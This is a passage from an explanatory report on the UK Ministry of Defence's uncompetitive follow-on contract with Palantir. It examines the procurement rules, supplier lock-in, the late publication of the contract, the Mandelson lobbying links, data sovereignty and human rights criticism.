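Alternatively, the MOD may have been thinking about price controls. A "qualifying defence contract" comes under the Single Source Contract Regulations 2014, which regulate the pricing of defence contracts awarded without competition. Officials may have chosen the category because its wording matched the type of contract, without meaning to change the legal ground. If the follow-on agreement falls under those regulations, the MOD had some protection against overcharging. The notices do not establish why officials chose the category or whether the regulations apply.

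### Could the MOD have avoided this dependence?

Green's main criticism is about planning. In his view, the reasons the MOD gave in 2025 were foreseeable in 2022, and the department had three years to prepare for a competition. He argues this in several steps in Empty City:

1. In the December 2022 press release, Palantir presented the deal as part of a plan for where British defence needed to be by 2030. The contract lasted only until 2025.
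2. A department that comes to rely on a supplier's own software is at that supplier's mercy when the contract ends, unless it has arranged a way out.
3. The usual arrangement is an exit management plan, which sets out how another company could take over. Schedule 17 of the 2022 contract has that title.
4. In 2025 the MOD claimed that it could not change supplier without serious disruption. Whatever plan it had was therefore not good enough to allow a competition.

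Green calls this "a severe public procurement failure", even if the MOD had a good reason not to advertise the first contract. He blames the department rather than Palantir, which he thinks acted lawfully and took the opportunity it was given. He expects the same to happen at the end of each contract if nothing changes. RUSI's *Times Radio* (2026) similarly says that government departments in general sign very long contracts, or have "created dependencies" and then basically have to renew.

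The redacted contract supports parts of this argument. It was due to expire automatically on a fixed date, so the MOD knew from the start when it would need a replacement. Under clause 32A, the MOD's rights to use Palantir's software and any intellectual property specific to the project depend on four schedules, including the exit plan. Beyond what those schedules grant, neither side acquires rights in the other's intellectual property (clause 32B). The MOD has not published any of the schedules, so outsiders don't know whether it could take the data models and applications built for it to another supplier, or keep using the software during a handover.

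The last step of Green's argument is weaker than the others. An exit plan can require a supplier to hand over data and documents and to help its successor, but changing supplier would still mean rebuilding applications, getting them accredited and retraining users. The MOD could have had a sound plan and still found changing supplier too disruptive, or it could have been satisfied with the software and never tried to use the plan.

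The armed forces had used Palantir's software for years before 2022, and the Navy already relied on it, so a competition that year would have faced some of the same obstacles.

The MOD could have held a competition even if changing supplier was expensive. It could have started early and asked bidders to include the cost of switching in their prices. Palantir would have had an advantage because it had nothing to rebuild, but it would still have had to compete on price. The MOD could also have planned an overlap between suppliers, or invited bids for some of the newer applications while leaving the live operational systems alone. It is not known whether it considered any of these options.

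Ministers have mostly replied that the armed forces need the software. According to UK Defence Journal, the defence minister Lord Coaker told the Lords that the MOD had based the direct award on its judgement of Palantir's capabilities and delivery record. That may be a good reason to want Palantir, but neither paragraph 6 nor paragraph 7 makes a supplier's quality a ground for avoiding competition, and a strong supplier would normally expect to do well in one.

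Coaker also quoted a Conservative former procurement minister, who had accepted that the MOD is right to award many contracts without competition. But the former minister was criticising this award, as the Commons debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Ministry of Defence: Palantir Contracts* shows. Just before the quoted remark, he had asked why there was no competition with British firms, and he went on to raise questions about lobbying. His remark is a fair reply to anyone who thinks direct awards are always wrong, but it does not establish that there were good reasons for this one.

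### Did Palantir's investment pledge influence the award?

Green argues that the promised £1.5bn should have played no part in the decision, because a public body should not award a contract in return for money spent elsewhere. Otherwise, a company could win by promising a large sum to the wider economy, even if its product cost more or worked less well.

Schedule 5 supports him, since it contains no exception for suppliers that promise to invest. The MOD did not mention the investment in its transparency notice. It did include jobs and training in the contract's "social value" terms, but unlike a general promise to invest in Britain, these are obligations on the supplier that the MOD says it will monitor.

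Pollard blurred this distinction when he told the Commons that the partnership was part of developing the new agreement, though he later insisted that the MOD had negotiated the two separately. There is no direct evidence that officials counted the £1.5bn in Palantir's favour when they chose a direct award.

The order of events could still have affected the decision not to hold a competition. By September 2025 the government had publicly celebrated Palantir's investment and its plan to base its European defence business in London. If the MOD had opened the enterprise agreement to competition that autumn, the government's new partner might have lost its main MOD contract. Ministers may have felt some pressure to avoid that, even if nobody wrote the investment pledge into the case for the award. The business case would help show how officials reasoned, but the MOD has not released it.

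### Did the Treasury approve the contract?

Pollard gave two written answers on 24 February 2026 that are difficult to reconcile. One MP asked whether the Defence Secretary had discussed the cost with the Treasury before signing. Pollard replied that the MOD had followed all required approvals processes, and that this "included HM Treasury", the Cabinet Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Parallel Parliament). When asked which year's budget would cover the cost, he said that "no separate HM Treasury approval was required" because the money came from the MOD's delegated budgets (Parallel Parliament).

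Both statements could be true. A delegated budget is money that the Treasury has already allowed a department to spend within agreed limits. Treasury officials might have joined a wider review of the purchase without having to approve the funding separately. But the first answer implies that the Treasury approved this contract, and the second suggests that it may not have needed to. Pollard did not say whether the two departments' ministers had discussed the cost, which was the original question.

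The Treasury's role matters because there were no competing bids to show whether £240.6m was a reasonable price. If the Treasury checked only that the MOD could afford the contract, any check on the price itself was left to the MOD and the other two departments. Pollard said that "all necessary commercial and financial scrutiny" took place, but gave no details.

### Why has the MOD not published the follow-on contract?

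The *Procurement Act 2023* requires a department to publish any contract worth more than £5m within 90 days of entering into it, with some exceptions that do not cover this award. The 90 days began with the signature on 30 December 2025 and ended on 29 March 2026. According to the government's *Guidance* on contract details notices, the department must attach the contract to the notice but may redact information the Act exempts from publication.

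The MOD did not publish the contract by the deadline. In its January notice, it wrote that a redacted copy "can be made available upon request" after 90 days, "in line with the Procurement Act 2023". As Amin reported, the Act has no such provision. The official who blamed an "admin error" told him that the department had not withheld the contract for any particular reason. On 6 November the MOD promised a redacted copy, but it had not appeared by 12 November, seven and a half months after the deadline. There appears to have been no report of its publication by early December.

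The explanation is believable, but officials did more than miss a deadline. Two months earlier, the MOD had put the incorrect "upon request" arrangement in writing, which suggests that they misunderstood the law or did not check it. Other public bodies have also been slow to publish contracts. Amin cites research by the campaign group Transparency International, which found that three in ten contracts signed under the Act were still unpublished. Chris Smith, a procurement specialist, told him that a misunderstanding of the Act would be "deeply worrying" in such a closely scrutinised case.

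The MOD was more open about the 2022 agreement, for which it at least published the main terms. In clause 12, it also promised to withhold "Transparency Information" only in exceptional circumstances, and to explain publicly what it had left out and why. It is unclear how much of the contract that promise covers, because the definitions are in Schedule 1, which is unpublished.

A redacted copy of the follow-on agreement could show whether the MOD has secured better exit terms for March 2029, when it will again have to renew, replace the software or hold a competition. If the copy again omits the schedules, it may reveal little about those terms. The contract is also unlikely to explain why there was no competition. Amin's newsletter has made a freedom of information request for the documents behind the award, which are more likely to show whether officials looked at alternatives.

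## What else do MPs and campaign groups object to, and how has the government replied?

The lack of competition was only one of the complaints Pollard faced on 10 February 2026, when the Conservative defence spokesman James Cartlidge called him to the Commons with an urgent question. Parallel Parliament's record of the debate includes critics from five parties and several independents, and they wanted different things. Cartlidge said the matter was "not about Palantir or any other US company" and asked defence ministers to publish their correspondence with Peter Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington. Labour's Clive Lewis wanted the government to move away from companies close to Donald Trump, and his colleague Chris Vince asked for more investment in British technology firms. The Green MP Ellie Chowns called for the MOD to cancel the contract. Jim Shannon of the Democratic Unionist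 Party welcomed the contract but wanted an assurance that Palantir hadn't won it through connections.

The Lords discussed the subject the next day. According to Parallel Parliament, the Labour peer Lord Watts was "not particularly worried" about how the MOD had awarded the contract, but he asked about value for money and opportunities for British industry.

An early day motion dated 11 February, *Government contract with Palantir Technologies* (UK Parliament, 2026), attracted 37 signatures. MPs use these motions to register an opinion, and the Commons rarely debates them. At least 17 signatories were from the governing Labour Party, and others were Greens, Plaid Cymru members and independents. The motion concedes that the direct award "may be justified under the Procurement Act 2023". It expresses concern about alleged human rights violations and asks the government to publish all its records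 of the decision, but doesn't call for the contract to be cancelled.

### Mandelson and the visit to Palantir

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, visited Palantir's Washington office with Mandelson on 27 February 2025 and met Alex Karp. *Peter Mandelson's Fixing of Keir Starmer's Visit to Spytech Firm Palantir* (Overton and Colbert, 2025) reported that Mandelson had arranged the visit. Palantir was a client of Global Counsel, the lobbying firm Mandelson had co-founded.

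Mandelson left the firm's board in 2024 but kept a significant stake. Officials had advised that his interest would have to end if he became ambassador, according to Byline Times' *My Personal Pride and Joy* (2026). *Peter Mandelson advised UK PM to pile praise on Trump, emails show* (Cole, 2026) reports that he remained a shareholder until February 2026. He therefore had a financial interest in the firm, which Palantir was paying, when he took Starmer to Palantir, and this was a conflict of interest whether or not he acted on it.

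Lord Coaker told the Lords that nobody had taken minutes when Starmer visited Palantir, but that it was "a routine visit". As he understood it, Starmer saw a short presentation, toured the premises and met staff. Starmer also called the visit routine when MPs asked him about it in April, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson Humble Address* (2026). Pollard pointed out that a Conservative defence secretary, Ben Wallace, had met Karp in 2021.

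Pollard had been less forthcoming than Coaker about the minutes. The day before Coaker's answer, he repeatedly told MPs that the question was for Downing Street. Westminster Brief's *Point of Order* (2026) records an MP's later complaint that the Cabinet Office had already confirmed in October 2025 that no minutes existed. Without minutes, outsiders can't check whether Starmer and Karp discussed the MOD's enterprise agreement, which had nine months left to run.

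The government's main reply is that the decision to award the contract was Defence Secretary John Healey's "and his alone". Pollard said Mandelson had "no influence" on it. The Conservative Sir Julian Smith objected that the issue was the run-up to the decision, and asked whether Mandelson had been involved at any stage. Pollard answered that governments normally look for things to announce before a state visit, and that the papers due for publication should answer the remaining questions. His denial covers the award more clearly than the discussions before it.

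#### What the released papers show

In February 2026 the Commons passed a Humble Address, a motion requiring the government to hand over documents about Mandelson's appointment and his time as ambassador. The government released papers in March, June and November.

The Cabinet Office's *Part of a Return to an Address* (2026) includes emails from late August 2025, when officials were drafting a defence statement for Trump's state visit. One official, passing on questions from Downing Street, asked who at the MOD was leading on "the potential Palantir announcement". On 27 August the embassy's senior defence official replied that Andy Start, the MOD's National Armaments Director, was responsible for it and that Healey's office had asked for urgent advice.

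Mandelson's deputy, James Roscoe, forwarded this to Mandelson in case he was in touch with Healey. Two minutes later Mandelson wrote, "I am reluctant to intervene on Palantir." Roscoe replied that he would keep pressing the defence official.

Mandelson gave no reason. He may have been thinking of his shares in Global Counsel, or have thought others were already handling the matter. The exchange is evidence that he was not lobbying Healey for Palantir that week, but it also shows that his embassy was pursuing the announcement. The emails appear to concern the September partnership and contain no request to award the December contract or to avoid a competition.

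Other papers show Mandelson making or receiving introductions. On 22 July 2025 he asked Starmer's aides whether the prime minister would like to meet Peter Thiel. In March an investor in Palantir had invited him to a defence technology forum in Washington, which he was to attend "with Louis". Byline Times identifies "Louis" as Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir's UK business. Dyer (2026) reports in *Mandelson files reveal further extent of former ambassador's 'overseas contacts'* that, while ambassador, Mandelson also tried to arrange a lunch between his former firm, Global Counsel, and a Trump adviser. This suggests that he was willing to use his post to help the firm, though it doesn't connect the lunch to Palantir.

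In his farewell letter, Mandelson used the words "personal pride and joy" about the US-UK Technology Partnership, an agreement between the two governments that is much wider than the Palantir deal. Byline Times quotes the letter and applies the phrase to the Palantir deal, but the documents don't support that reading.

The papers are incomplete. The government redacted all of a letter Mandelson sent Starmer on 21 August about the state visit and technology. It says it redacted references to Palantir only where Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee agreed that publication would harm national security or international relations. No minister or special adviser decided any redactions, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson Humble Address* (2026).

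The searches focused on Mandelson's direct exchanges with ministers and the most senior officials and advisers, so they could have missed discussions with more junior staff. Mandelson declined to provide information from his personal phone. The Metropolitan Police hold further documents, and a minister refused to speculate about their contents, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026).

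On this evidence, Mandelson gave Palantir access to the prime minister, and his embassy pushed for an announcement involving the company. Neither fact shows that he influenced the December award. The MOD already relied on the software and had its own reasons to renew.

MPs and peers also asked about a £4m donation to Labour from Quadrature, a hedge fund that Labour's John McDonnell said had "massive investments in Palantir". Pollard offered to look into it, and Coaker said the government would not allow such things to influence a contract. Nobody in either debate presented evidence that the donation had influenced one.

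### Officials who joined Palantir

Barney Kistruck was the MOD's industrial strategy director until August 2025. Amin and Geoghegan report in Democracy for Sale that he joined Palantir nine days after leaving that post. Greenberg reports in *MoD Signs £240M Contract with US-owned Palantir* that openDemocracy found the company had hired four former MOD staff, including Kistruck, before the follow-on agreement. Labour's Jon Trickett put the number of senior civil servants at "at least five or six".

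The MOD set conditions on Kistruck's move. He could not use government information to give Palantir an unfair advantage or draw on his government contacts, and for 12 months he could not advise on bids for government contracts. The MOD awarded and signed the follow-on agreement within those 12 months, so if he kept to the terms, he did not advise Palantir on its bid for that deal. Palantir told The Register that its employees must follow any non-compete clauses that bind them. Pollard told Trickett that staff who move to any defence contractor have obligations, and he praised Palantir for employing veterans.

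These conditions limit what a former official can do, but someone who has worked on industrial strategy still knows how the MOD makes decisions and what it wants from suppliers, even if he never discloses a document. There is no public evidence that Kistruck broke his conditions.

Chowns asked Pollard to stop a party that Palantir was reportedly holding for MOD officials in February 2026. In his reply, Pollard criticised the Greens' defence policy and did not mention the party. At least 11 MOD officials attended a Palantir party in London that month, according to records that the campaign group Foxglove obtained under freedom of information law.

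#### Palantir's review of how the MOD buys software

Palantir also helped review the MOD's buying rules. In June 2025 the ministry set up the Defence Industrial Joint Council, where ministers and officials meet the heads of major suppliers. At its second meeting, in September, the MOD asked Palantir and five other members how it could buy software faster. Amin and Geoghegan obtained the council's papers and found that Palantir had led this work.

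Mosley presented the result, a 23-page report called "The Need for Speed", to Pollard and senior procurement officials in February 2026. It argued that there was "too much paperwork" and that someone could block a purchase at too many points. Its 35 recommendations included giving less senior civil servants the power to approve deals and letting the MOD "scale proven contracts without new competitions".

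A senior MOD official promised to take each recommendation forward. By May the department had carried out "many" of them and rejected one outright. Some of the other 34 could still have been under consideration or only partly accepted. According to the minutes, Mosley welcomed how the MOD had received the work.

The review cannot be the reason for the direct award of the follow-on agreement, because Mosley presented it after the MOD had signed the contract. The review could matter more when the agreement ends in March 2029. Its recommendation to let the MOD expand "proven" contracts without competition would benefit the companies that already hold them, and Palantir holds one of the largest for software. It is unclear whether the MOD has adopted the recommendation.

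Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption accepted that defence procurement needs to be faster, but said the MOD should have asked independent experts. She called for the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, to review whether the MOD follows its rules on conflicts of interest. Suppliers know where the delays are, so the MOD would have reason to ask them. But it also asked a group of them to propose the remedies, and the council has no members from universities or civil society who might have challenged their answers.

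### Who controls the data, and who knows how to use it?

The Liberal Democrat Calum Miller told the Commons there was a "genuine risk" of data reaching the White House, and asked for a guarantee that Palantir's data would not leave the MOD. Pollard replied that UK defence data remain under MOD control and stay in the United Kingdom. He said the MOD also controls the system Palantir's software runs on, and that the contract forbids changes without the MOD's consent. In a later written answer reported by UK Defence Journal, he said the MOD owns all data used and developed in the software.

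These assurances are substantial but differ from the guarantee Miller requested, because the MOD could still consent to changes. Pollard also said the data would be available to the "broader supply chain" where needed. When the Liberal Democrat Baroness Brinton asked for an assurance that data would not go to Palantir, Coaker again said nothing could happen without the government's consent. Neither minister explained whether Palantir's engineers can see MOD data when they maintain the software.

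Data kept in Britain may still be subject to American law. As a reader commented under UK Defence Journal's report, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to demand data that US technology companies hold abroad. Palantir may have nothing to hand over if the MOD's data is on systems that only the MOD can open. The contract might show whether Palantir has access, but the MOD has not published it.

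In the Lords, Lord Fox accepted that the data would be protected, but argued that sovereignty means "not just owning the data but knowing how to use it". He said the MOD is handing that expertise to one American supplier. Coaker replied again that the data are in Britain and under MOD control, which Fox had already accepted. Moments earlier, Coaker had said that the 2022 agreement enabled Palantir to "embed itself in all sorts of operations".

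If Palantir withdrew its support, by choice or on the US government's orders, the MOD would still own all its records, and they would still be in Britain. A planner choosing trucks for an exercise could look up each vehicle's service history. But she might lose the application that links trucks to parts and depots, or find that nobody in her department could repair it. Owning the data would make it easier to rebuild the system elsewhere, but would not give the MOD a working replacement in the meantime.

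Ministers and their critics also mean different things by "sovereignty". Ministers mostly mean legal control of data, while Fox meant the ability to operate without a particular foreign company. The House of Lords Library notes that there is little agreement on what digital sovereignty looks like.

Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee largely sided with Fox in June 2026. In its summary, *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), the cross-party committee called the company's growing role an "unacceptable point of weakness". It said that relying on a few US-based providers could leave plans for public services "at the mercy" of foreign actors, and it wanted a strategy to end vendor lock-in and develop British alternatives. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, made a similar case in Civil Service World's *The government's overreliance on firms like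 Palantir is undermining its vision* (2026).

The committee's findings apply only partly to the MOD. It was examining digital government, and it wanted ministers to end the NHS contract. But according to LBC, it also named "national security infrastructure", alongside healthcare, as an area where the government should avoid "debilitating dependencies".

The committee also said that companies other than Palantir could supply the "middleware", or connecting software, that public bodies need. Later that month, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that officials had advised him that only Palantir could meet the MOD's requirement. Both statements could be true if the MOD needs something that most public bodies don't, such as a system already accredited for secret data.

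Clive Lewis told the Commons that the Swiss army had rejected Palantir on national security grounds. Pollard did not respond to this point, but said that Britain would work with foreign companies where no British company could do the job, or where the foreign companies could do it faster, better or cheaper. The Swiss army reached a different judgement from the MOD, but Switzerland is neutral and outside NATO, so compatibility with NATO's Palantir systems, a large part of the MOD's case, would matter less there.

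The government has also been inconsistent about Palantir's status. In February, Pollard called the company "a strategic supplier to the Ministry of Defence". In March, according to Colbert, the Cabinet Office told the Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley that Palantir was not a strategic supplier and that the government did not plan to make it one. Each of the 36 companies on the Cabinet Office's list of strategic suppliers has a Crown Representative, who oversees its dealings with the whole of government. Pollard may have been using the phrase loosely, but Palantir is not on the list and so has no Crown Representative.

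### Human rights

Some critics object to the contract because of Palantir's work for other governments, and would do so even if the MOD had held a competition and owned all the software. In January 2024 the company formed a "strategic partnership" with Israel to support its "war-related missions", according to Greenberg. Palantir also works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American immigration agency. In January 2026 ICE agents shot dead two people in Minneapolis.

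Labour's Neil Duncan-Jordan told the Commons that Israel had used Palantir's technology to destroy "entire neighbourhoods, schools and hospitals", and asked why Britain still signed contracts with the company. Dave Doogan of the Scottish National Party called Palantir "complicit" in the destruction of Palestine and in ICE's actions. The independent MP Jeremy Corbyn asked for an ethical procurement policy across government.

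Campaign groups have concentrated on the NHS. In *Palantir Briefing March 2026* (2026), the health charity Medact warns that using Palantir's platform could link NHS purchasing to alleged abuses. It cites an appeal to states to bar companies such as Palantir from public contracts, which would include defence contracts. Amnesty International UK promoted a week of international protests against the company in autumn 2026.

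Palantir's partnership with Israel and its work for ICE are well documented, but its part in particular attacks is less clear. None of the MPs who spoke on 10 February cited evidence connecting its software to an identified strike in Gaza. The critics' case doesn't depend entirely on such a link, because a government could decide not to fund a company that supports a military campaign the government considers unlawful, whatever the software's exact role.

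Ministers have not answered that argument directly. Pollard told Duncan-Jordan that Palantir's services keep British troops safe and that all contracts go through the necessary assessment. When Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, raised Gaza and ICE in June, the minister replied that the government's contracts are with Palantir UK and Britain keeps control of its data. He acknowledged that governments face moral dilemmas, but argued that refusing Palantir would weaken the armed forces. However, Britain's control of its data does not affect what the company does in Gaza, and a contract with the British subsidiary still brings business to the same group.

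Palantir's general answer is that elected governments should make these choices. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records that Mosley appeared before MPs on 8 July 2025. According to Prospect, he told them that Palantir does not "pick and choose which government policies we will support". This position is reasonable in that voters can remove a government but not a software company. But an elected government can still act unlawfully, and Palantir does turn down some work. Mosley later ruled out helping with the UK's digital identity scheme, citing "a lot of controversy around it". Since the company can decline an elected government's policy, its critics want to know why it doesn't do so in Israel or for ICE.

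### The position of Andy Burnham's government

Starmer stood down in July 2026 and Andy Burnham succeeded him as prime minister. Labour members called for an end to the government's Palantir contracts at the party's conference that autumn. Colbert also cites a Financial Times report that the government was looking for British alternatives to the company, including some that could take over its NHS data platform.

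The NHS contract contains a break clause that the government can use in 2027, so Burnham has to decide whether to use it. The MOD appears to face no comparable public deadline, and Burnham's government does not seem to have announced any plan to end or shorten the follow-on agreement.

The MOD began looking for other defence suppliers before Burnham took office. In June a minister in Starmer's government told the Lords that it was looking at smaller firms and other companies "so that we have a competitive process in future". He presented this as preparation for the next contract and defended the current one.

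In November, Lewis put another question to the government, asking the Foreign Office for its view of decisions in France, Switzerland and the German army to leave or exclude Palantir on national security grounds. The minister Chris Elmore replied on 24 November that the department had no contracts with Palantir and so had not assessed leaving one, according to UK Parliament. He added that any decision to exclude a supplier is made case by case. His answer covered only the Foreign Office, so it did not commit the MOD. If Burnham ends the NHS contract in 2027, the MOD could still use Palantir's software until March 2029.
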